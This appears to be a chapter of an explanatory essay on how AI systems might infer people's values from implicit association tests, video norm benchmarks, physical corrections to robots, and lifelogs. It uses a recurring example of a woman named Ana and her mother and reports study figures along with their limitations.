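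Researchers long took this kind of mismatch as evidence of a hidden attitude. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues that it mostly reflects measurement error. Schimmack is a prominent critic of the test, but some of the paper's figures are useful whichever side is right.

One set of data comes from more than 3,000 medical students who took the race IAT and rated their own attitudes three times over six years. Their first and last IAT scores correlated at 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and their first and last self-ratings correlated at 0.43. If the IAT and the self-ratings measured the same attitude with only random error, a standard formula predicts a correlation of about 0.41 between them, but the actual correlation was about 0.20.

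The IAT therefore measures something fairly stable that the self-ratings miss. This could be a hidden attitude or a side effect of the test, such as how well a person copes when the keys change. Schimmack favours the second kind of explanation, but we cannot tell from the scores alone which is right.

A better test is whether the IAT improves predictions of what people do. According to Schimmack, a meta-analysis cited by the IAT's defenders implies that even a perfectly reliable IAT would explain only about 2% of the variation in the outcomes studied beyond what self-reports explain. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* (2022) gives Greenwald's reply that statistically small effects can have large consequences for society.

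Even this check can depend on how researchers analyse the data. Schimmack and two defenders of the test, Vianello and Bar-Anan, used the same data to estimate how well people's political attitudes explained their past votes. Vianello and Bar-Anan estimated a weight of 0.66 for implicit attitudes and 0.10 for self-reported ones, while Schimmack estimated 0.11 for implicit attitudes and 0.71 for self-reported ones.

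Schimmack also reviewed eight studies of whether IATs about death and suicide help predict suicide attempts over the next few months, beyond what people say about themselves. This use would be important, and the predictions are checked against an event rather than a report. Five studies found that the tests helped, but most of the eight were too small to detect a modest effect reliably, and six came from one laboratory.

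*Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* (2023) also cites research in which people predicted their own IAT results accurately. This suggests that the attitudes are not very hidden, and that researchers may be able to learn much the same thing by asking a better question. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* notes that the same person's score can change considerably from one sitting to the next, and that the test should not be used to label anyone as racist or sexist.

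### Reactions that people reject

Even a sensor that detected every reaction correctly would not show whether a reaction expressed a value. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* distinguishes first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wanting to be free of the craving for the drug.

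Frankfurt compared three addicts. The first hates the addiction and wants to act on the desire to abstain. The second is happy to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, acts on whichever desire is strongest and does not care which one that is. A scanner that measured craving might give the same accurate reading for all three. But an AI system that responded by supplying the drug would act against what the first addict wants on reflection.

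Milder reactions raise the same problem. Suppose Ana's mother makes friends with a neighbour who has severe burns on his face, and Ana flinches whenever he comes to the door. She is ashamed of this and wants him to join them for Sunday lunch. A camera could detect the flinch, and Ana would not deny it. If an assistant treated the flinch as a preference and arranged for her to avoid him, it would serve a reaction she rejects. She might also reject the association behind a high IAT score, even if the score measured it correctly.

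Another philosopher, Gary Watson, objected that second-order desires are still only desires, and asked why they should have special authority. Such desires can also come from fear or social pressure. A gay man who grew up believing his attraction to men was sinful may sincerely want to be rid of it. Years later, he may decide that the attraction was a better guide to what mattered to him than his rejection of it.

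A sensor that registered his attraction would have correctly detected something he might have denied. But the same kind of reading from the addict who hates his addiction would show a craving that he still rejects after long reflection. The two men differ in what they would come to endorse. A researcher could try to build a decoder for endorsement, but would face the criterion problem again, because the decoder would have to be trained on what people say they endorse.

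## Learning values from video and from physical contact with robots

Video can record both a person's reactions and what she is reacting to, while a heart-rate monitor or EEG cap records only the reactions. If Ana's pulse quickens at Sunday lunch, a camera could show that her mother had just begun to get up from the table. People who work beside a robot can also provide evidence of their values by pushing it when it does something they dislike.

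### What people do, feel and think right

A model could learn three different things from a video of that lunch: what people do (daughters often hold their mothers' arms), how they feel about it (Ana is anxious), or what they think is right (Ana should steady her mother without lifting her).

The footage shows only what people do. To teach a model about feelings or about right and wrong, researchers also have to collect people's reports of their feelings and their moral judgements, because conduct is a poor substitute for either. Footage of a thousand family lunches would include many people hauling frail relatives up by the arm, and a model trained only to predict what happens next would learn to do the same.

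### Predicting how viewers feel

*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large-scale attempt to predict feelings from video, based on the premise that emotions are strong indicators of what people value. Crowdworkers watched 61,046 short clips and chose which of 27 emotions each one evoked most strongly. The researchers removed the sound so that music could not influence the viewers' emotions. The best model's top guess was among the viewers' three strongest emotions 68.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a model that always guessed "amusement".

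Nine crowdworkers also judged which of two clips was more pleasant, and the best model picked the same clip in 86.7% of pairs. The same model scored only 63.4% without earlier training on recognising human actions, so that training helps a model predict how viewers will feel. But the researchers kept only pairs on which at least eight of the nine people agreed, so the 86.7% leaves out clips that divide viewers. They also warn that their labels do not represent individuals or a broad range of cultures.

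Pleasantness is also different from value. Ana might find a film about neglect in care homes distressing and still think she ought to watch it. A system that chose her films by predicted pleasantness would not show it to her.

### Values in TikTok clips

Starovolsky-Shitrit, Neduva and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Nothing*, tried to detect values directly. Trained annotators watched 885 TikTok clips by influencers popular with children and adolescents. They marked whether each clip endorsed, went against or did neither for each of 19 values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including achievement, tradition and caring. In one clip, an influencer who has never played tennis tries to return a professional's serves and keeps missing. The annotators marked the clip as endorsing achievement, because he kept trying, and as going against "face", the value of avoiding humiliation.

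The best results came from having Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write a script of each clip and then identify values from the script. This gave an F1 score of 0.45, compared with 0.40 when the model worked directly from the video. The advantage was greatest for values that a clip went against, often through irony (0.36 compared with 0.26). But the script could omit details. In one clip, an influencer pretending to drive a car appeared to float around the room and bump into objects, and the script left out that he was moving.

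These labels describe a clip's message, which may differ from its creator's convictions. For example, an influencer may stage a contest because contests attract viewers.

### Norms in first-person video

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell what a person in a video should do next, using 1,853 multiple-choice questions about clips filmed from that person's point of view. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. Keeping a distance would be safe and stepping in would help the partner, and the correct answer is to get to dry ground first. The best model chose both the right action and the right reason 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. When the researchers examined 100 of the tasks, they traced more than 70% of the models' errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misreading the scene.

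The human score is high partly because the researchers discarded 58.3% of the initial items and required two people to confirm each remaining answer. All the annotators were from the United States. Rezaei and colleagues say the benchmark records norms and should not be used as a guide to how people ought to behave.

*NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that other people often disagree with EgoNormia's answers. For a clip of someone mowing a lawn, EgoNormia's answer was to rake up the clippings, but the new annotators thought the person should finish the strip. Li and colleagues therefore had annotators list every reasonable action, with the visible facts and reasons that supported it. When two people independently annotated 20 of the clips, their agreement was 0.91 for the reasons and 0.81 for the list of reasonable actions, but only 0.61 for the best action. People seem to agree more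 about what is acceptable than about what is best, so a test with one right answer partly measures how well a model predicts the annotators' favourite action.

In a small trial, three people each named an action for 30 clips, and their average match with the annotated actions was 0.257. All 12 models scored higher on the full set of clips, between 0.281 and 0.386. Li and colleagues do not treat this as a fair comparison between people and models, but it shows that a reasonable answer can still score low.

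### Copying what others do

Models also confuse what people in a scene are doing with what the viewer should do. In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the option "none of the above" in 543 EgoNormia questions with something another person in the clip was doing. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 32.4%, and it picked the new option about half the time. When the new option came from an unrelated clip, its accuracy fell only to 62.6%.

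Jung and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions in which copying someone else would clearly be wrong. One picture shows a baseball game from behind home plate, where the umpire stands. The right answer is to lean forward and judge the pitch, but one model chose to hold the bat ready, as the batter was doing. The best model scored 66.1%, and a person who answered 200 of the questions scored 94.5%. Further training on an existing set of first-person material lowered the average score of five open models from 29.9% to 18.2%. Training on examples of this specific task raised one model's score from 29.0% to 75.2%.

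### Following a norm that nobody mentions

A model that can pick the right answer from a list may still ignore a social norm when pursuing a goal. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on everyday goals in 550 simulated scenes. The models could reach each goal by following a norm or by breaking it, for example by using a crosswalk or cutting straight across the road. They reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%.

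The models followed norms much more often when reminded of them. They complied in 43.9% of trials when the instructions named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and in 63.8% when the instructions stated the rule. In scenes where the model should have washed a dish after using it, compliance rose from zero to 42.7%. The models could therefore often act on a norm they did not apply unprompted. Newer models may do better, and the scenes were synthetic and covered only 11 kinds of task.

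Models can also judge intentions too early. *AIRIS* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on first-person clips, showing them only what had happened up to each question. The best scored 93.6% on noticing cues such as gaze and gestures. But when experts thought it was too early to tell what someone intended, the models guessed anyway in 26% to 51% of cases, depending on the type of model. A care robot with this fault would reach for Ana's mother before she had a chance to stand by herself.

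No model chose a completely correct reaction more than 14.7% of the time. A completely correct reaction meant being right about whether to step in, what kind of action to take, the exact action and, where relevant, what kind of thing to say. This is a strict standard, since a model that got each of four independent choices right 60% of the time would get all four right only 13% of the time.

### Whether text lacks values or only detail

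If models learned about values better from video than from text, that might mean text leaves values out. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on this question. It compared a text-only model with a multimodal one, which takes in images or video as well as text, using 2,180 emotional videos of about five seconds each. The multimodal model processed three clips at a time and picked the one whose emotional effect differed most from the others, and the text-only model did the same from written captions. The researchers used millions of these choices to calculate how similar the clips were according to each model, then compared the results with brain scans of five people who had watched the clips.

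The multimodal model predicted the brain activity better than the text-only model did, and better than crowdworkers' average ratings of their own feelings about the clips. Those ratings did not come from the five people in the scanner, so the study does not show that an AI model understood those people's feelings better than they did.

The comparison between the models also has limits. The models came from different developers and differed in size, so video was not the only difference. Some of the brain areas where the multimodal model did better are visual areas, and a model that has seen a clip could match activity there without understanding feelings any better. When the researchers sorted the clips into emotion categories, the text-only model did about as well as the multimodal one (72% compared with 70%).

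These results suggest that captions lack sensory detail. They do not show that text lacks values, because the study measured emotions and a caption of a sentence or two is a small sample of what someone could write about a clip. To show that text lacks values, researchers would need to find a judgement that people make from the video but that a model could not predict from any written description, however full.

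Norm benchmarks give mixed results on whether video works better than text. On EgoNormia, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45.3% with video and 30.7% with a written description of the scene. Rezaei and colleagues see this as a fundamental limitation of language, but another AI model wrote the descriptions and may have left out what mattered. In the TikTok study, the model did better with a script than with video, although it had written the script from the same video. The script could hardly have contained more evidence than the video, so the model must have been worse at using evidence directly from video.

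Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect. Gemini 3 Pro followed the unstated norm in 21.6% of scenes when it had only the images, and in 67.1% when it also had a description of the relevant objects and their locations. Adding five general norms retrieved from a large database raised the figure only to 24.5%. However, people who knew which facts mattered had written the descriptions. Someone who mentions that a door leads to a private bedroom has already made much of the judgment about whether to open it.

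Video therefore contains details that a writer may omit, including the movement that let Fuchs recognise Gold on film. A fuller description might also supply some of this missing data. A model must still pick out which details in a video matter, and current models often do this badly.

### Learning from a push

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat a person's push as evidence that its reward function is wrong. Most robots instead treat a push as a disturbance, according to Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021). They give way while the person is pushing and then go back to what they were doing.

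The robot describes each possible path by a few numbers called features, such as how close the path stays to the table. It multiplies each feature by a weight, which represents how much the person cares about it, and adds up the results to get the path's reward. When someone pushes the arm, the robot works out the path the push implies and updates its weights:

$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} + \text{step size} \times (\text{features of corrected path} - \text{features of planned path})$$

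Suppose a robot is carrying a cup, and Ana pushes its arm down so that the cup stays 2 units closer to the table. With a step size of 0.3, the robot adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to its weight on closeness to the table. If that weight was 0.1, it becomes 0.7.

The lower path might also take longer. The table compares the two paths for a robot that started with a weight of −1 on each second of travel.

| | Planned path | Corrected path |
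|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the table | 2 | 4 |
| Seconds taken | 4 | 5 |
| Reward before the push | −3.8 | −4.6 |
| Reward if the robot updates both weights | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Reward if it updates only closeness | −2.6 | −2.2 |

The robot preferred the higher path before the push and prefers the lower one afterwards, so Ana does not have to push it again. But if it updates both weights, it also changes its weight on time from −1 to −0.7, as though the push meant that she minds waiting less. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. One remedy is to update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which here is closeness. In their experiments, robots that learned from pushes did their tasks better and left people more satisfied.

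Pushes can also depend on one another. If Ana lifts the arm to clear a vase and then lowers it on the other side, a robot that treats the pushes separately may add 0.6 to a weight and then subtract it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses this by having the robot interpret a series of pushes together.

### When the robot has no feature for the reason

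The update rule can adjust only the weights the robot already has. Suppose Ana's mother pushes the arm down because it is blocking her view of Ana across the table. The robot has no feature for her view, so it adds 0.6 to the weight on closeness and then carries every cup low, even when she is eating alone. If she is standing the next time, she may push the arm up to see past it, and the robot will subtract what it added.

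More pushes would not solve this, because the robot would only adjust the weight up and down without ever learning the reason for them. The problem is still a lack of data, though, since a camera that tracked where people were looking could supply the missing feature.

Researchers have tried two remedies. In one, described in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot checks how well any set of weights could explain a person's push. If none explains it well, the robot learns little from it. This prevents some wrong inferences, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

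In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues let people teach the robot a new feature by hand. A person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, and a neural network learns what changed along the way. Ana's mother could move the arm from the middle of her view to the edge several times, without defining "in the way". But the robot's sensors would still have to record where she was sitting and looking, and she would have to realise that the robot had misunderstood her.

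### Feedback as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats seemingly very different kinds of feedback, such as a push, a comparison and a press of the off switch, as choices from a set of options, even if the person doesn't think of them that way. Each option represents some behaviour by the robot and has a reward. As is common in inverse reinforcement learning, the robot assumes that people usually pick the best option but sometimes make random mistakes. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with each reward multiplied by a number, β, which is higher for people who make fewer mistakes.

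Someone who corrects a robot arm by pushing it is choosing among all the pushes she could have given. When she is near the off switch, she is choosing between pressing it and letting the robot continue.

A person's decision not to stop a robot can therefore be informative. Suppose β is 2, stopping the robot is worth 0 to Ana, and letting it continue is worth 1. She will let it continue 88% of the time. If letting it continue is worth −1, she will do so only 12% of the time. Leaving the robot running is thus some evidence that she approves. But if she doesn't know where the switch is, she didn't choose to leave it running, so the robot can't learn anything about her values from it.

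Someone also has to supply β. Reversing the signs of both β and every reward leaves the predicted choices the same, just as the contrary and skilled accounts of Ana's drinking predicted the same behaviour. Assuming that β is positive rules out the reversed version, but this remains an assumption. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) found that robots learn better when researchers estimate β from people's behaviour for each kind of feedback. Overestimating β can badly distort what a robot learns, because the robot then gives too much weight to people's mistakes as evidence of what they value.

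### What a room and a face reveal

People also leave evidence of their preferences in their surroundings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered a robot that arrives in a room people have already been using. If a vase in the way is still intact, people have probably been walking around it, so the robot should do the same even if nobody mentions the vase.

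For example, if a careless person has a 10% chance of knocking over the vase each time she passes and a careful person has a 1% chance, the vase has a 12% chance of surviving 20 passes by the careless person and an 82% chance with the careful one. Finding it intact therefore makes it much more likely that the person is careful. Shah and colleagues' method needed a model of how actions change the room. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues learned such a model from data and used it to teach simulated robots skills from very few snapshots.

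The state of a room is often a less clear sign of what someone wants than a push against a robot. Ana may leave a lamp broken because she likes a dim room, can't afford to repair it or hasn't noticed. A robot that assumed she had arranged everything as she wanted would preserve problems she couldn't fix or hadn't noticed, along with the things she likes.

People's facial reactions can provide evidence of what they value while a robot is still acting. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed people watching an AI agent drive a simulated taxi. They trained a model to estimate how good or bad each event was based on the viewers' facial reactions, and used live reactions to improve the agent's driving. The same model could also help evaluate a robot arm's movements in a different task.

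The researchers knew which events were good because the game had a score and they had given viewers a reason to want it to be high. Ana's home has no such score. If she grimaces while the robot helps her mother, she may disapprove of the robot or be upset that her mother needs help. *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences for Their Behavior* (Candon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used people's nonverbal reactions to predict how they wanted an AI partner to play a video game. This comes closer to measuring preferences, though only about a game. The studies that trained robots on EEG error signals had a similar gap between what they measured and what people prefer.

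### Which tacit knowledge these methods reach

Physical correction is best suited to somatic tacit knowledge, one of Collins's three kinds. Ana cannot say how firmly to hold her mother's arm, but she could put her hand over a robot's and ease its grip until it felt right. The robot could record that pressure, but the pressure alone would not show that she was protecting her mother's dignity, so the robot might use the same gentle grip when her mother was about to fall.

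These methods capture relational tacit knowledge only indirectly. A camera could record that Ana always changes the subject when a guest mentions money, and a robot could learn to avoid the topic, but neither would reveal the old debt or her mother's shame about it.

Norm benchmarks test collective tacit knowledge, and the models have clearly absorbed some of it, since they often act properly once reminded of a rule. The benchmarks record this knowledge as verdicts from a particular group of annotators. If a clip showed Ana's mother refusing a second helping, annotators from another background might mark "take the plate away" as the respectful answer, even though a good host in Ana's family would offer again.

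## What a continuous record of one life adds

A camera at one Sunday lunch would record an hour of Ana's behavior, while a lifelog could cover years of lunches, the night shifts before them, and what she said about the lunches on the way home. Some of what single choices leave out might show up only over years.

### From MyLifeBits to the Bee

*FOCAL* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes early lifelogging systems such as MyLifeBits and SenseCam as concentrating on recording and retrieval. Microsoft's MyLifeBits stored the papers, photographs and messages of the computer scientist Gordon Bell. SenseCam, also from Microsoft, was a camera worn around the neck that took pictures automatically. The owner still had to look through the archive and decide what it meant, which language models can now do.

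The devices on sale in 2026 mostly record sound. TechRadar's *Amazon really wants AI listening wherever you go* describes two versions of Amazon's Bee, a $74.99 wearable and a $99.99 phone attachment, and mentions similar features on the latest Apple Watches. The basic Bee service has a 14-day memory. Amazon advertises insights drawn from months of conversations, emails, calendar entries and health data, including the gap between how customers think they spend their time and how they actually spend it.

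### How a recording becomes a claim about values

Suppose Ana comes off a night shift, phones her mother and says in a flat voice, "No, it's fine, I'll come." Her wristband records the sound but not her face, and the software that transcribes the call leaves out her tone. A language model summarises the call as "Ana agreed to visit her mother", and a memory system files this with similar entries under "visits her mother regularly". When someone later asks what matters to Ana, another model infers that she values family. That may be true, but the record no longer contains the evidence of how she felt about going. Amazon's Bee wearable discards its audio after transcription, according to Storyboard18's *Amazon unveils Bee, a Wearable AI Companion, at CES 2026* (2026), so no later system could recover her tone.

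Transcription also introduces errors. A couple who wore Limitless Pendants told Marketplace, in *What it's like to have an AI wearable record everything you say*, that the device often mixed them up and was poor at recognizing sarcasm. Early reviewers of the Bee found that it confused real conversations with television, according to The Independent's *Amazon buys AI wristband that listens to everything you say*. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*, tried to transcribe a week of real household audio, but speech recognition failed too often in noisy rooms, so they had a language model invent dialogue from summaries of the video instead.

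Most systems also reduce video to text before they reason about it. The memory systems in *EgoCITE* (2026) work mainly from captions and transcripts in 30-second windows, and the one in *Beyond the Timeline* (2026) builds its memory from video without sound. Body signals can lose even more detail. *DailyLLM* (Tian, Ren and colleagues, 2025) turns phone and watch readings into a written diary, and for most physiological sensors it keeps only the last reading in each time window, which might be two minutes long. If Ana's pulse jumped when her mother stumbled but settled within a minute, the diary could miss the jump.

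Summarising loses more information. Zheng and colleagues tested memory systems on a simulated year of conversations by having GPT-4o-mini answer open-ended questions from what each system had stored.

| Memory system | Text kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stores passages unchanged | All | 38% |
| MemOS (summaries) | 62% | 26% |
| Mem0 (short factual statements) | 35% | 11% |

Discarding material can also help, if a system discards the right things. Yin and colleagues built a logger for computer screens that examines only selected screenshots and keeps a separate memory for each task. Its summaries contained 61% of the key information, compared with 38% for a system that described every screenshot. But the tasks were things like editing a video, where the key information is fairly clear. A logger of Ana's life would have to select what matters to her before it had learned what that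 is.

### Tests of memory over weeks and years

Many of the tests use EgoLife, a set of recordings from six people who lived together for a week and wore cameras for about eight hours a day. *Searching Ultra-Long Videos with Decision Models* (2026) describes two of them. EgoLifeQA has 500 questions about one participant, some of which come after almost 52 hours of video. EgoMemReason has 500 questions about all six participants, on matters such as the order of events or how often something happened, and each question requires evidence from about five separate moments on average. *EgoMemReason* (2026) converted the video into text before generating the questions, so they are unlikely to cover anything the text left out.

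*EgoMonth* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, with 301 hours of video from 20 people over 20 to 120 days and 1,443 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, averaged 71.8% across 14 kinds of question, compared with 94.2% for people who had watched the videos and 25% for guessing. It scored 84.8% on questions about habits and 81.3% on personality, but only 52.0% on questions that involved counting events. Habits are easier because they recur, so a model that misses one instance can find another.

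The personality result is weaker than it looks. Annotators wrote the answers after watching the footage, so a high score means the model agreed with another observer about the wearer. Every model's score was a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests there were only 16 personality questions. Although the recordings spanned months, they averaged less than 14 minutes a day.

In *To Memories and Beyond* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), seven people supplied 2,508 photographs and videos from several years of their lives, with notes on what each one meant to them, and checked the answers to questions about themselves. The best model scored 82.6% on questions of fact and 76.4% on questions about habits, motives and changes in preference. When models had to rank options in the order the person would prefer, the best score was 59.2%, or about 59 of every 100 pairs ordered correctly, compared with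 50 for random ranking.

Memory systems that gave a model about 1% of the archive's text predicted preferences about as well as the same model did with all of it, so a shortage of memory did not cause the low score on preferences. The model also answered questions of fact about as well from captions as from the pictures themselves. But when the researchers removed the accompanying text, including the owners' notes, the score on habits and motives fell from 74.8% to 62.4%. Much of what the model seemed to learn from the photographs therefore came from what their owners had written about them. The ranking score rose slightly, from 59.2% to 61.4%, though with seven people and 182 ranking questions this could be chance.

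### What duration can show

A long record can distinguish a habit from an accident. One missed Sunday lunch might suggest that Ana doesn't care much about it. But if she went on 92 of 104 Sundays, and nine of the 12 she missed came after a double shift, exhaustion is a better explanation. A long record can also show what Ana chooses when her circumstances change, such as when her mother moves house or the bus stops running. Those choices can rule out some explanations of what she wants.

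A long record can also reveal conflicts between what people say they value and what they do. Karynn Ikeda, one of the Limitless wearers, told Marketplace that she most needed to see the unflattering things she says when she is being defensive. People tend to forget or soften such moments. If Ana describes herself as patient and her log contains 30 occasions when she snapped at her mother, the log cannot establish whether she values patience but fails to live up to it, or just likes to say she is patient. But asking her about those occasions would be much more precise than asking "Do you value patience?"

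Regret is more informative when it recurs. Ana might regret a third glass of wine once only because she has a headache. If she regretted it on 40 out of 45 occasions, in different moods and when talking to different people, it would be more plausible that she drinks the third glass on impulse, at least to anyone who accepts that her settled view the next day should count.

Finally, preferences change over the years, and a system has to decide which ones are current. Zhou and colleagues give each item in a person's profile three scores:

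$$\text{support} = 1 - e^{-n/3} \qquad \text{duration} = 1 - e^{-d/150} \qquad \text{recency} = e^{-r/60}$$

Here *n* is the number of times the item came up, *d* is the number of days between the first and last mention, and *r* is the number of days since the last. The system combines the three scores, with weights that depend on how much each varies across the person's profile, and instructs the model to prioritize items with a high total. This table applies the formulas to two items from Ana's life.

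| | Likes noodles | Promised her mother never to put her in a home without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 50 | 1 |
| Days from first to last mention | 700 | 0 |
| Days since last mention | 7 | 200 |
| Support | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Duration | 0.99 | 0 |
| Recency | 0.89 | 0.04 |

The noodles score higher than the promise on all three measures, so they would outrank it whatever the weights. How often something comes up is a good guide to a person's routine, but it is a poor way to tell what she would be most ashamed to betray. In the experiments, the scores improved answers about habits and motives by 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Their effect on predicting preferences ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 1.2.

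### Whether more data predicts a person better

The best evidence that rich personal data helps comes from interviews. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, about their life stories and their views on society. A language model then read each transcript and predicted how that person would answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results:

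| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With interviews and surveys together, the agents closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers. The original 2024 version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the agents' accuracy divided by people's own. On the current data, always guessing the most common answer would score about 75% by that measure, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds.

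More interview text soon added little accuracy. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews also did not improve predictions in economic games, where people divided or risked real money. The average error was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than predicting the group average for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how people act on them when something is at stake. A lifelog records actions, so it might improve these predictions, but the experiments did not test one.

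"Digital twins", models built to imitate a particular person, have done worse on unfamiliar questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They measured accuracy by how close each prediction was to the person's answer, so predicting 6 when someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The twins scored 0.748, models given only 14 demographic details scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629.

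A model can score well on such a measure by predicting a typical answer for everyone. To serve Ana, it has to know how she differs from other people. Peng and colleagues also measured whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. This correlation was 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for the demographic ones. The 500 answers helped, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

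Later work suggests the same. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict personality scores from a person's writing and found that many models' predictions stayed close to the population average, with GPT-4 a partial exception. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a benchmark in which giving a chat model a description of a person did not improve its predictions about that person. Park and colleagues had more success, perhaps partly because their interviews covered subjects close to the survey questions. They estimate that the transcripts contained explicit answers to about 10% of the questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another 40%.

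Phones come closer to a lifelog because they record behaviour. In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020) collected 25 million events from the phones of 624 volunteers over 30 days, including calls, music, app use and movement. Predictions from these data had a typical correlation of 0.37 with the volunteers' scores on a personality questionnaire. Behaviour alone can therefore partly predict personality traits, but a questionnaire could have measured the same traits in a few minutes.

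Such patterns may not hold for other people or other years. In *GLOBEM* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues collected phone and wearable data from more than 500 people at two institutions over two years, and re-created nine published methods for detecting depression. The methods transferred poorly between institutions and years. Eight general techniques for improving transfer did barely better than always guessing the more common result, and the researchers' own method brought only a modest improvement.

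### The sampling problem

Major decisions would probably take up little of a continuous record of one life. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has 58,400 waking hours in a decade. Suppose that in one decade Ana moves house twice, marries once and changes career once. If each decision took 100 hours of viewings, arguments and paperwork, all four would fill less than 1% of the record. The same decade would contain more than 10,000 meals. Chen and colleagues similarly note that decisive events in their footage are scattered thinly among routines. In the archives that Zhou and colleagues collected, 815 items were tagged as leisure and eight as medical or care.

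The small number of large decisions also makes any theory about them hard to check. If a model predicted Ana's behaviour on 520 Sundays, researchers could measure its accuracy to within about four percentage points. But if each of her four major decisions had two options, a model that guessed at random would still predict all four correctly one time in 16. Recording her for another year would add thousands of hours of data but perhaps no major decisions.

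Small choices can stand in for large ones when the same priorities govern both, as they sometimes do. Someone who gives up every Sunday for her mother will probably give up more if her mother falls ill. But Ana might take the bus every day to save a few pounds and still turn down a large pay rise to stay near her mother. Her daily savings would then be a misleading guide to how much money matters to her.

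The record also leaves out the options Ana did not take. Any method that infers values from choices needs to know what the person was choosing between. Staying at her hospital suggests a strong attachment to something at home if she refused a better job in another city, but very little if nobody offered her one. Video of her at work afterward would look the same in both cases. A refusal by email might leave a trace, but a decision not to look for a job would not. No recording could show whether she would have been happy in the other city, because she never moved there.

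Interviewing Ana would partly solve the sampling problem. Park and colleagues' interviewer began by asking people to tell the story of their lives, including any major events, which directs attention to moments that are hard to find in a continuous record. The interview lasted two hours, or about 0.03% of a year's waking time. So although part of the sampling problem comes from a lack of data, a different kind of data would help more than more hours of the same kind. Ana could explain in an interview why she stayed, and a lifelog could then help check whether her account fits what she did at the time.

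### Borrowing from other people's records

A developer might reply that a model could combine Ana's four decisions with other people's records. If 100,000 people kept lifelogs, their records would include many career changes and decisions about elderly parents, and a model could learn how choices like these relate to the rest of a life.

Park and colleagues' results give this reply some support. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions it would be tested on. Given a new person's interview and surveys, the model predicted 75.2% of that person's answers correctly, compared with 69.0% without the training. When it was trained and tested with demographic details alone, it got 62.2% right. Other people's records therefore helped mainly when combined with detailed knowledge of the individual.

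But those participants had all answered the same questions. Decisions about an elderly parent depend on details that differ from family to family, such as an old promise, a brother who won't help or a flat with too many stairs. The depression studies also found that patterns learned from one group can fail in another. Even when people resemble each other closely, the prediction favours the majority. Suppose 700 out of 1,000 women in Ana's position would take their mothers in, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from the other 300. A model that predicted "take her in" every time would be right 70% of the time and wrong about all 300. More records would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which group Ana belongs to.

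Other people's records also have a more modest use. They could include what happened afterwards, such as how many of the 700 were glad of their decision five years later and what the others wished they had known. Ana could weigh that information herself, and it would be useful even if no model could predict her decision.

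## Values that are unformed or held in common

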